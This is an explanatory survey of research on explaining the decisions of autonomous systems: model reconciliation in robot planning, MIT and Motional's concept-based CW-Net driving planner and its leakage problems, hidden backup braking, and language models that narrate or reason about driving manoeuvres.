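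*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) extends this approach to machines that combine discrete choices with continuously changing quantities such as speed or charge. It covers questions about replacing one action with another, or requiring an action to come before or after a certain time. No general procedure can settle whether a plan exists for systems like these, so when the constrained planner finds nothing, the operator's idea may be impossible or the planner may have missed a way to do it. Sarwar adds a separate check that can sometimes prove there is no plan within a set limit. Without such a proof, an accurate message would be "no such plan found" rather than "impossible".

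### Must and may in a team of robots

Someone supervising several robots has questions about order and dependence, such as when two robots will clear an obstacle, why a robot isn't rescuing a victim, or what the team will do next. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) generated answers to these "when", "why not" and "what" questions for teams in which each robot has its own learned controller and sees only its immediate surroundings.

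The software runs the robot team many times in simulation and records which tasks came before which. When the robots act independently, the record often doesn't show the order of two tasks. The software then looks for the smallest set of conditions that distinguishes situations where the robots did the task from those where they didn't. It uses "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those that are unsettled. One answer in the experiment was that after robot 2 checks the stairs, the team will rescue a victim and remove an obstacle, and may also fight a fire.

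The 21 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, each used these explanations and a simpler kind that explained every robot separately and stated only what was certain. With each kind, they answered six questions about what the robots would do. They answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations for all three types of question, and by very large margins (2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations). They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven measures of quality and took no longer to answer.

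Differences that large partly reflect how the researchers wrote the test. One question asked participants to select every task that *could* follow the check of the stairs. The new explanation listed the possible tasks, while the simpler one omitted the "may" entries needed for a correct answer. The experiment shows that people can read and use a statement of uncertainty, but it provides less evidence of whether they came to understand the team.

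An explanation can also be too complete to be useful to an operator. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question listed 153 conditions, all of them "may" conditions. The simpler method's answer was no more useful, with 267 supposedly certain conditions.

Boggess and colleagues also tested new summaries of the whole team's behaviour against an older type, with another 20 people. Participants answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the older ones, but rated the new ones higher on only one of seven measures. As in Winikoff's experiment, people's preferences did not reliably show which explanations helped them.

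### Telling operators only what they don't know

Miller's survey also found that people fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes. An autonomous system can do this through model reconciliation. It compares its own model of the task with the operator's, finds the differences that make its plan look wrong to the operator, and states only those.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with the Fetch robot, which may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and crouches before moving. To carry a block across a room, it plans four actions: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put down the block. To a person who doesn't know about the risk of toppling, tucking the arm seems unnecessary. The robot can explain the step by telling the person one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm. In the person's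 corrected model, the four-step plan is the shortest one that works.

Formally, let R be the robot's model, H the person's model, and C(p, M) the cost of plan p in model M. The robot's plan p has the lowest cost in R, but some other plan has a lower cost in H. An explanation is a set of changes, all taken from R, that turns H into a new model H′. It succeeds if C(p, H′) ≤ C(q, H′) for every alternative plan q. The software searches through possible versions of H′, altering one fact at a time, until it finds the smallest set of changes that works. Chakraborti and colleagues call the result a minimally complete explanation. "Complete" means only that no other plan looks better to the person, so the explanation may leave out a great deal.

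Suppose the assistant would have sent the delivery vehicle down a side street instead of past the lorry. If the side street is closed, the vehicle only needs to tell the assistant that. The vehicle's map may also show a different road width from the assistant's, but the vehicle leaves this out if correcting it wouldn't change which plan looks best.

An explanation this short can stop making sense when the person learns another true fact. The person told about the tucked arm still doesn't know that the robot has to crouch to move, or that tucking the arm makes it crouch automatically. If they later learn only that it has to crouch, the plan will seem to be missing a step. The robot could prevent this by also saying at the start that tucking its arm lowers its body. Over a long shift with many plans to explain, the extra sentence is probably worth it.

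People don't keep their explanations this short unless someone asks them to. In a follow-up to *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) had students play a robot in a damaged building and explain its routes to a teammate with an outdated map. The 12 students given no instruction about length mostly marked every difference between the maps, while another ten, asked to give as little information as necessary, mostly marked the minimum. Many in the first group also added written comments, and participants were less sure that corrections to the map were sufficient than that they were necessary. The maps were small and there was no time limit, so marking everything took little effort.

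More than one set of changes may be the smallest possible, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites research showing that people value some of these sets more than others.

### When the operator's model is unknown

All of this depends on knowing H, the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that a robot would have to learn this model, but for the sake of argument they assumed it was available in the same formal language as the robot's own. They also assumed that the person could work out the best plan as well as the software could. These assumptions might be acceptable for two partners who work together every day. They fit a robotaxi company badly, since the vehicle has no information about which assistant will answer.

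The same problem arises when one worker hands an unfinished task to another. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) argue that the newcomer's beliefs are "unavailable in principle", because the report has to exist before anyone can question the newcomer and perhaps before anyone knows who it will be. They instead compare the system's log with the departing worker's notes and build the report from both, keeping track of conflicts. In 13 test cases, the combined report preserved more useful information than either source, according to a formula that estimates how much searching the report would save. No newcomer used the reports. For a pool of assistants, the equivalent would be to start each request with a standard account of the vehicle's situation and tailor it to the individual assistant later.

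An assistant who is already on the line can at least ask a question, and questions reveal what the person asking believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A user who asks "why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently believes that the robot can recognise such cups, has located this one and is able to grasp it. A language model checks these assumptions against the robot's records. It can report that the robot doesn't recognise this kind of object, hasn't located this one, never learned the action, or has to do something else first. If the model finds no disagreement, the robot replies that it can grasp the cup after all.

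The researchers ran 40 test cases three times each. The explanation was correct every time when the robot hadn't located the object, and 79% of the time when some other condition was unmet. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's records. For instance, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. Adding a glossary raised the 79% to 92%. A similar model given only the camera image and general background did considerably worse, so much of the accuracy depended on the robot's own records. The researchers have not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

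Model reconciliation has another weakness that better guesses about the operator won't fix. In its basic form, it moves the operator's model towards the system's, even where the system is wrong. If the delivery vehicle has mistaken a queueing lorry for a parked one, a well-chosen explanation will pass the mistake on to the assistant. Saying "the vehicle has classified the lorry as parked" instead of "the lorry is parked" can help a little, because it invites the assistant to check. If the assistant has made the same mistake as the vehicle, there is no difference between their models to report, so the explanation will leave it out.

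*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that neither the person nor the robot is likely to start with a complete model, and lets each correct the other in conversation. The wheelchair robot of Besch and colleagues also accepts corrections. If it refuses to open a microwave because its records show the door is already open, the user can say the door is closed, and the robot changes its records. If the user insists that a cup is there, the robot first checks its camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, it adds the cup to its records on the user's word. This seems reasonable when the user is sitting in front of the cup, but less so when the user is far away and looking at a screen, as in Austin.

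## Building explanations into the controller

Winikoff's agent has a program that lists its beliefs, goals and preferences, so it could explain why it fetched its own staff card. A learned controller has no such list, and an after-the-fact explanation may not identify the real cause of its actions. Engineers can instead change the controller so that it must compute each decision from quantities that people can read.

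Researchers at MIT and Motional built explanations into the planner of a self-driving car using a method they call the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

### How CW-Net chooses a trajectory

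The planner works from the perception software's description of the scene, which covers the objects around the car, the map and the route. Before the researchers modified it, the planner chose a trajectory from this description in four steps:

1. A scene encoder, H, compresses the description into a string of numbers, h.
2. A trajectory generator, G, proposes k candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. Another encoder, E, combines h with each candidate τᵢ into a new string of numbers, zᵢ, which represents driving that trajectory in that scene.
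4. A reward layer, R, turns each zᵢ into a single score for how closely the trajectory resembles human driving.

The planner chooses the candidate with the highest score. The researchers had trained it on 80 hours of expert driving, using a technique that infers a scoring rule from examples of good behaviour. A person can't interpret the numbers in zᵢ individually.

CW-Net keeps the first three steps and replaces the fourth. A concept classifier, C, converts zᵢ into a probability for each of several named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new reward layer, R′, then scores the trajectory using only those probabilities. The planner selects trajectory number î, where

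î = argmaxᵢ r′ᵢ and r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

Here "argmax" means the value of i that gives the largest score.

The researchers kept the weights of H, G and E fixed and trained C and R′ together. The classifier, C, learned its concepts from driving scenes labelled by scenario type. The new reward layer, R′, learned which trajectory to prefer from the original planner's choices. CW-Net therefore learned to copy the original planner, including its flaws, and the researchers didn't have to retrain the whole network.

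In simulations on nuPlan, a public benchmark for driving planners, CW-Net's results were within 1% of the original planner's on every measure.

### A calculation with two trajectories

Suppose a car has two candidate trajectories, one that stops beside a parked van and one that drives on. This example uses invented numbers and a simplified reward layer, which multiplies each concept's probability by a fixed weight and adds the results.

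| Concept | Weight | Stop | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Close to another vehicle | −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Close to cyclist | −3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total score** | | **0.8** | **0.2** |

The score for stopping is (2 × 0.8) − (1 × 0.5) − (3 × 0.1) = 0.8. Driving on scores 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the car stops. The first weight is positive because human drivers usually slow down in scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", and a trajectory that slows down looks more like those examples.

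If the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" were zero for both candidates, the scores would be −0.8 and −0.6 and the car would drive on, so that concept decided the outcome. Being close to another vehicle counted against stopping. The cyclist made no difference because its probability was the same for both candidates.

The display in the test car showed the concept probabilities for the chosen trajectory as percentages, which in this example would be 80%, 50% and 10%. A driver might reasonably conclude from them that the car stopped partly because it was close to another vehicle. To correct that impression, the display would also need to show the weights and the probabilities for driving on, because the percentages alone give possible causes but not the contrast described in the previous section.

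### Three road tests

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, and an engineer and a researcher rode along. Besides the percentages, the screen showed the detected objects on a map and the trajectory the planner had chosen. According to Motional's account of the work, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), the experimental planner had "notable gaps", so it made plenty of mistakes to explain.

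In one test, the car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver drove the car away from them manually and switched self-driving back on. The probability fell and the car set off.

This fits the explanation on the display, though moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. The test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the classifier ran alongside the original reward layer and had no influence on the choice, so the driver saw an after-the-fact explanation. It seems to have helped, but it isn't evidence for building explanations into the decision.

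Elsewhere, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaking shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place. Its speed and that probability followed almost the same curves as before, with differences of 1.6 and 1.12, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

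That is good evidence against the cone but weaker evidence for the concept, because something else in the scene could have caused both the peak and the stop. The display also couldn't show what made an empty road resemble one with a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest also showing specific training examples that resemble the current scene.

In the remaining test, the driver repeatedly approached a cyclist, switching to self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. Anyone watching from outside would have concluded that the car handled cyclists well. The driver gradually noticed the low probability and began switching to self-driving at lower speeds.

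A later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no inputs for cyclists. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a rule-based backup system had overridden it each time.

Kenny and colleagues present these three cases as examples of explanations helping, so the cases don't show how often an explanation would help on an ordinary drive. The cyclist case is still the most persuasive, because the car's good behaviour had hidden a dangerous fault and the display gave the driver a reason to doubt that behaviour.

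### From wrong beliefs to predictions

The preprint also reports an online study in which 120 people followed simulated versions of the three situations from the driver's position. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a very large difference of 1.58 standard deviations.

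The result shows that the explanations led people to give up a wrong belief, but not that they acquired the right one or could predict what the car would do in a new place. Ratings also varied much more among the people who saw CW-Net's explanations (a standard deviation of 1.63, compared with 0.89), so some of them probably still agreed with the driver.

The version in *Nature* comes closer to testing prediction. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes two online studies. One had nine Motional experts and 30 people without expertise. The other, on situation awareness, compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed 99 participants after attention checks. This is a more demanding test than a comparison with a generic explanation, since speed and steering already give some warning of what a car is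 about to do.

The explanations improved people's predictions, including predictions about surprising events in the 99-person study. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* calls the improvement significant but doesn't give its size, so it can't be compared with the preprint's 3.37 and 5.46. Those figures also use a different measure, ratings of agreement with a belief.

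The material also changed, from reconstructions of test-track events in the preprint's study to recordings from Las Vegas roads in the later studies. A person was driving the car in the recordings used for the 99-person study, so that study may be a better test of whether concepts help people follow a traffic scene than of whether they help people foresee a planner's mistakes.

None of these studies measured whether people took over at better moments or avoided crashes. The Rundown reports, citing the project's web page, that the drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. A safety driver with about a second to react won't have that time. The cyclist test suggests a more realistic use, in which the driver learns over several approaches that the planner has a blind spot and is more careful afterward.

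### When most labels are wrong

Kenny and colleagues also tested the concept classifier on scenes held out from its training. Its average precision was 23%, meaning that when it reported a concept, the concept was present less than a quarter of the time. Its average recall was 77%, so it missed about a quarter of the cases in which a concept was present. Average accuracy was 54%.

To see what this means for a driver, take 1,000 scenes, of which 160 contain a stopped vehicle ahead, and suppose that the classifier has exactly average precision and recall. (A share of about 160 makes the three averages roughly consistent with one another.)

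| | Stopped vehicle ahead | No stopped vehicle | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports one | 123 | 412 | 535 |
| Classifier doesn't report one | 37 | 428 | 465 |

Before looking at the display, the driver should put the chance of a stopped vehicle at 16%. That chance rises to 23% if the display reports one and falls to 8% if it does not. As a description of the road, the label is of little use, particularly to someone who can look through the windscreen.

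The label is more useful as a description of the planner than of the road. In the cone test, "approaching stopped vehicle" was apparently the reason the car braked, even though there was no stopped vehicle. Across the tests, the car tended to slow down when the probability for that concept was above 50%, whether or not a vehicle was there. A label that is often wrong about the road can still help a driver predict unnecessary braking, as long as the planner acts on it.

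The display should attribute the judgement to the machine, as in the parked lorry example, with wording such as "Planner is reacting as if to a stopped vehicle". A remote assistant needs this even more than a safety driver does, because the assistant sees the road only through the vehicle's own cameras.

The classifier may have improved since the preprint. MIT News reports that the researchers trained it on 130 million labelled examples and says this lets it identify concepts accurately in many settings. The Rundown notes that the validation results published with the *Nature* article still show classification errors.

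### Information hidden in the scores

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the final choice depends only on the concept scores. This is true of the main design, and it is a stronger guarantee than most explanations offer. But the guarantee doesn't cover the names the driver reads next to the scores, and a score may include information that its name doesn't describe.

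CW-Net takes its concept layer from concept bottleneck models, neural networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then base their answer on those predictions. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a part of the network that predicts a concept well can still carry information about other things, despite what the word "bottleneck" suggests.

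This is possible because a score is a number, which can carry more detail than a yes or no. The network might produce 0.81 in one situation and 0.84 in another, and the next layer might learn to respond differently to each, while a person would read both as "probably a stopped vehicle". Researchers call the extra information leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to classify people as male and does so by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't necessarily make the model perform worse.

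There are two reasons to suspect it in CW-Net. The first is that the concepts are types of scenario, while the planner chooses between trajectories within a single scenario. A vehicle stopped ahead is there whether the car brakes gently, brakes hard or carries on. If the concept scores contained only the type of scenario, every candidate trajectory would get the same scores and the reward layer could not choose between them. The scores must therefore also vary with the trajectory. Some of that variation fits the concept names, since one path may pass closer to a cyclist than another, but it is harder to see how the names could account for every difference between two speeds in the same lane.

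The other reason is that CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner, even though its classifier describes scenes poorly, with 23% precision. A planner that relied only on the plain meaning of such unreliable labels would probably drive worse. The second training signal could explain this. When two layers train together, the pressure to copy the original planner's choices normally reaches the classifier too, and could train it to pass on whatever information the reward layer needs. This explanation is inferred from the design, and a measurement would be better evidence.

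Several measurements exist. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0)

Suppose a perfect reasoner who knew the true concepts in a scene would pick the right trajectory 60% of the time, and the model picks it 75% of the time. The extra 15 percentage points must have come from something other than the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* starts with the concepts least relevant to the task and compares how well the true labels and the model's scores predict the answer. If the scores for irrelevant concepts do much better than the labels, they contain information about the answer that the labels don't. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separately measures extra information about the task and extra information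 about other concepts. The second measure would show whether CW-Net's cyclist score also carried information about stopped vehicles.

Leakage matters most when people try to correct the system. Suppose an assistant can see that the road is clear and sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero. If the score also contains information about the width of the gap, the correction removes that information too, and the planner may behave unexpectedly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that interventions on leaky models can cause erratic behaviour and reduce accuracy. An interface that lets operators edit concepts therefore needs testing with the edits they are likely to make.

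Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a penalty during training so that each part of the concept layer keeps only the information relevant to its concept. In CW-Net, a strict penalty might remove information the reward layer uses to choose between trajectories. The engineers could then add concepts that describe trajectories, such as "leaves less than a metre to the parked car", or accept worse driving.

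### When a backup system brakes

The car doesn't always do what the planner chooses. Tomov writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", but the same article describes a backup system braking the car for a cyclist. The concept scores can therefore be perfectly faithful to the planner and still not explain the car's behaviour.

Kenny and colleagues connected CW-Net to the car through Lab2Car, software that makes it safer to test experimental planners on real vehicles. Lab2Car treats the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, *Lab2Car*, 2024). It works out limits from the edges of the drivable area and the predicted movements of other road users, then calculates a smooth trajectory that stays within them.

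Heim and colleagues' own track tests show how thoroughly Lab2Car can hide a planner's faults. They first ran a learned planner, Urban Driver, with Lab2Car set to ignore other road users. The safety driver had to take over twice to prevent a collision because the planner failed to stop for the vehicle ahead. With the limits for other road users switched on, the car stopped safely and the driver never had to take over for that reason. Someone who saw only the second set of runs would have had no reason to distrust the planner, although it was the same in both.

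Kenny and colleagues attribute the braking in the cyclist test to the car's built-in rule-based systems, while MIT News calls it an emergency braking procedure. Either way, the driver had to infer from a missing signal that the planner wasn't responsible. A better display would name the component in control: "Backup system braking for cyclist. Planner would have continued." The driver could then have learned about the fault on the first approach instead of over several.

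A low concept score is also ambiguous by itself. The planner may have no information about the cyclist, or it may have the information but the classifier fails to recognise it. The preprint's conclusion suggests that the training data had too few cyclists or that the training method was ineffective, although its own analysis of the test had found that the inputs were missing. An engineer would fix each of these problems differently, but in every case the safety driver should approach cyclists slowly until someone has found the cause.

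### Looking for concepts in a trained planner

CW-Net's designers chose the concepts in advance, so the display can't reveal a habit they didn't think to name. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) instead looked for concepts that a planner had already learned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a larger set. They then tried to interpret each feature by examining the scenes and parts of the camera image that activated it, but not every feature had a clear meaning.

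Their results support the earlier warning about the percentages on CW-Net's display. In a scene where the planner chose to go straight on, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, but it counted against the chosen trajectory. A display of the most active features would have presented it as a reason for going straight.

They also found influences that nobody would have designed. Features for a car ahead affected the planner's score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because a car close in front often means a junction is nearby. In a second planner, disconnecting the rear camera changed nothing, which suggests that the planner had learned to ignore what was behind the car. An operator would never guess this, or the missing cyclist inputs, from the equipment on the roof.

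To check whether the features affected the planner's driving, Motzkus and Bernhard switched three of them off. The planner's overall score on a driving benchmark rose from 0.496 to 0.593. It kept to the drivable area more often and had fewer collisions, but its score for progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538. Switching features off gives more direct evidence of causation than watching a concept rise before the car brakes.

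Inserting the autoencoder lowered the planner's score from 0.524 to 0.496 even with every feature left on, whereas CW-Net's concept layer reduced performance by less than 1%. The method also has 256 features, many of them hard to name, so it suits engineers better than drivers. It could still help designers decide which concepts to put on the driver's display.

### Planners trained on explicit rules

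Another way to make a planner's behaviour easier to explain is to train it on rules that people already understand. In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) started with a planner that had learned to imitate recorded driving, producing trajectories by gradually removing noise from random ones. They added six rules to its training: avoid collisions, stay in lane, obey the speed limit, stay within what the car can physically do, drive smoothly and make progress towards the goal.

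Each rule has a cost that is close to zero when the trajectory obeys it and rises with the size of the violation. The training minimises

imitation error + 0.004 × Σ wᵢJᵢ

where Jᵢ is the adjusted cost of rule i and wᵢ is its weight. Collisions have the highest weight, at 2.5. On a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, the planner's collision score rose from 86.95 to 92.10, where higher is safer, and its progress score fell from 92.65 to 90.07.

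Ye and colleagues then added a small network that reports how much "pressure" each rule puts on the current trajectory, meaning how sharply the rule's cost would change if the trajectory changed slightly. They trained this network after freezing the planner, and its output doesn't alter the trajectory. By the definition used so far, its explanations are therefore after-the-fact, even though they appear at the same moment as the plan and the paper's title suggests that explanation is part of the planning. That description better fits CW-Net's main design, where changing a concept score can change the trajectory.

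Pressure can also mislead someone who reads it as the reason for an action. Suppose the car swerves well clear of a cyclist. It swerved to avoid a collision, but the new trajectory obeys the rule comfortably, so the pressure from that rule is close to zero. If the car had passed too close, the pressure would be high. Pressure works better as a warning that the plan is about to break a rule. Ye and colleagues tested it in much that way, by checking whether high pressure went with greater risk in the next two to eight seconds of simulated driving. For the operator, "this plan passes too close to the cyclist" would be a more accurate message than "swerving because of the cyclist".

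## Generating explanations with multimodal language models

Engineers can write a message such as "this plan passes too close to the cyclist" in advance because they chose the rule behind it, but they can't write one for every scene a vehicle will encounter. A multimodal language model, which takes images or other data as well as text, can generate a sentence for a scene that nobody anticipated.

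How much a language model's explanation reveals about the controller depends on how engineers connect the model to the controller. *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes vision-language models, which interpret the road while another system drives, from vision-language-action models, which also drive. A language model can also answer operators' questions by running other explanation software.

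The delivery vehicle behind the lorry can show how the arrangements differ. Its remote assistant asks, "Why pass the lorry rather than wait?" Suppose the vehicle has a conventional planner that treats any vehicle as parked once it has stood still for 40 seconds. The lorry's hazard lights are flashing, but the planner's rule doesn't use them, so the true answer is that the lorry hasn't moved for 40 seconds.

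### A separate model that narrates

The simplest arrangement adds a vision-language model without changing the controller. The model receives the camera video and a record of the vehicle's speed and steering, and describes what the vehicle is doing and why. It can work alongside any controller because it doesn't need access to the controller's inner workings.

When asked about the lorry, the model might generate the explanation "Passing because the lorry has stopped with its hazard lights on." This is wrong about this planner, though a sensible human observer would probably say the same. An assistant who believes this explanation will expect the vehicle to wait behind a lorry without hazard lights, but the vehicle will request permission to pass any lorry that queues for 40 seconds.

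More video wouldn't correct this mistake, because video doesn't show which inputs the planner uses or which alternatives it rejects. In the CW-Net cyclist test, a narrator would have reported that the car was stopping for the cyclist, without indicating that the backup system was braking.

In September 2023, the London company Wayve launched LINGO-1, an early system for narrating driving. Wayve's *Robot car talk* calls it an "open-loop driving commentator", meaning that its output didn't steer the car. People could ask it questions such as "Why did you slow down?" Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Fortune (2023) that it was about 60% as accurate as a human. The Decoder reported that LINGO-1's training data came only from the UK and that it could give wrong answers.

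A narrator runs beside the controller, so a slow answer doesn't delay the driving. It may, however, arrive after the moment it describes.

### A robot guide dog that explains its path

A narrator can give better explanations if it also receives the controller's plan. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tries this with a four-legged robot that leads a blind person by a rigid handle.

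A depth camera and an object detector list the type of each nearby object, its distance and how far it is to the left or right. The route planner supplies the robot's planned positions and headings. Software converts both into text, describing the path in steps such as "turn left", and sends only this text, not the images, to Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The prompt tells the model to respond as a robot guide dog in at most eight words, and a speech synthesiser reads out the reply, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

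The second half of that message is well supported because the planner supplied the path. The connection between the two halves is a guess, since the language model receives a list of objects and a path but nothing that links a particular object to a particular turn. The robot might instead be moving right because the corridor bends.

Twelve people tested the robot in an indoor corridor with chairs and passers-by. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Each person walked with the robot six times, twice with each of three versions, and rated the explanations from 1 to 5 after every walk.

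| Information sent to the language model | Time between messages | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles in one camera frame | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles in one frame, plus the planned path | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles in four frames, plus the planned path | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Young and colleagues conclude that explanations work best when they combine obstacles with the planned path, but their results support this only weakly. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference in overall satisfaction was between the two versions that included the path. The version with the most information did no better than the one without a path. It also spoke more often and used more camera frames than the other version with the path, so the experiment can't show which of these changes people disliked.

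The sighted participants found the more frequent messages excessive, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not. Two people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their responses matter because the robot is intended for blind and visually impaired people.

Trust and satisfaction scores were strongly correlated (0.95). The same people filled in both questionnaires after the same walk, so a pleasant walk could have raised both scores. The study didn't test whether the messages helped anyone predict the robot's next move.

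Some errors came from the inputs. The detector didn't recognise walls or support beams, so the language model couldn't warn participants about them, and a few people bumped into them. Other errors involved the route. When the system had path information, it sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. The published sample message generated without that information ends "Continue forward safely", although the language model had no data on where the robot was going.

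The two blind or visually impaired participants both liked the definite tone, and one said the robot "wasn't guessing". But eight words leave little room to express doubt, so a wrong message is likely to sound as certain as a right one. The three-second interval also matters, because someone walking at one metre per second covers three metres between messages.

### Reasoning written before the action

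A vision-language-action model needs no separate narrator, because the same system produces the explanation and the movement. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one that writes its reasoning before it generates a trajectory. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, worked out from the released code how the public version runs:

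1. The model receives the four most recent images from each of four cameras, the car's positions over the past 1.6 seconds, and a prompt asking for reasoning and then a trajectory.
2. A language decoder generates the reasoning one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one.
3. An action decoder starts from a random sequence of accelerations and curvatures and refines it in ten steps, using numbers that the language decoder has stored.
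4. Software converts the result, 64 pairs of values at intervals of 0.1 seconds, into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

Each refinement follows the rule

new actions = old actions + 0.1 × v(old actions, observations, reasoning)

where v is the correction that the action decoder calculates. The reasoning is therefore an input to the movement, which it never is for a narrator.

If this model drove the delivery vehicle, it might output "Nudge left to pass the stopped lorry with its hazard lights on" and then generate a path round the lorry. The hazard lights are now a credible reason for the path, because they were in the images and the text came before the path. The model can't have based the path on the 40-second wait, since its input covers less than two seconds. An assistant should know about this limit, because the model may not distinguish a lorry that has just stopped from one that has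 stood there for ten minutes.

The text still doesn't explain why the vehicle isn't waiting, which is what the assistant asked. The assistant could ask the model a follow-up question, but the answer would come after the choice and play no part in it. It would be an after-the-fact explanation, even though the same model produced it.

The written reasoning may also leave out things that shaped the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action decoder uses all the language decoder's stored numbers, which cover the images and past motion as well as the reasoning. It could therefore respond to a detail in an image that the text never mentions. CW-Net's reward layer had no input that bypassed its concept scores. The model also has no direct access to its own weights when it writes. The text and the path can contradict each other, which is why NVIDIA added a training reward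 for agreement between them.

The released model's inputs and outputs suit a short message. In NVIDIA's road tests, the whole process took 99 milliseconds. On a desktop computer, Jeon and colleagues found that preparing the inputs alone took about 250 milliseconds. Reasoning time grows with the number of tokens, so a fuller explanation delays the action. Jeon and colleagues cut the total delay by up to 69%, partly by generating one piece of reasoning for several candidate trajectories instead of one for each. The trajectories stayed about as varied, which suggests that most of the variety came from the random starting points rather than differences in the reasoning.

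A typical error is to omit the most relevant part of the scene. In an example from *Alpamayo-R1*, a car was approaching traffic cones and construction barriers. An early version of the driving model generated reasoning that described the car as following a red car and "not reacting to any specific agents or obstacles". NVIDIA then had another AI model score the reasoning against a reference text and trained the driving model to score higher. The average score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, and the new reasoning for this scene mentioned the cones.

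That improves the model's descriptions of the road, but rewarding the model for matching a reference trains it to produce the expected reasons, which aren't necessarily the ones that determined its path.

Learning to write out its reasoning seems to improve the model's driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for a version trained to produce only trajectories. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. These averages don't show that any particular sentence caused a particular manoeuvre.

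### Whose reasons the models learn

Models learn to explain driving from examples, most of which explain what a human driver did. For LINGO-1, expert drivers gave their reasons aloud as they drove around the UK. According to Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they’re thinking*, a driver might say that they were slowing down because a car was merging into their lane. The drivers followed a set protocol to keep their comments uniform.

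Such commentary has the advantage of coming from the person who made the decision. For the widely used BDD-X dataset of 2018, by contrast, annotators watched dashcam videos of other people driving and wrote down what each driver did and why, from the point of view of a driving instructor. Models trained on the dataset therefore learn from explanations that were themselves produced after the fact.

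Later work tied language more closely to driving. Wayve followed LINGO-1 with LINGO-2, which Automotive World's *Driving with Language* presents as the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a project involving Wayve researchers, argues that a model's answers about driving are useful only if they are aligned with its actions.

*AnchorReasoning* (2026) describes how datasets progressed from short justifications in BDD-X, to sets of questions and answers such as LingoQA, to chains of reasoning, with nuReasoning (2026) as the latest step. nuReasoning covers rare situations and includes reasoning about what would have happened if the car had acted differently. This is closer to what operators ask when they want to know why the car did something rather than wait.

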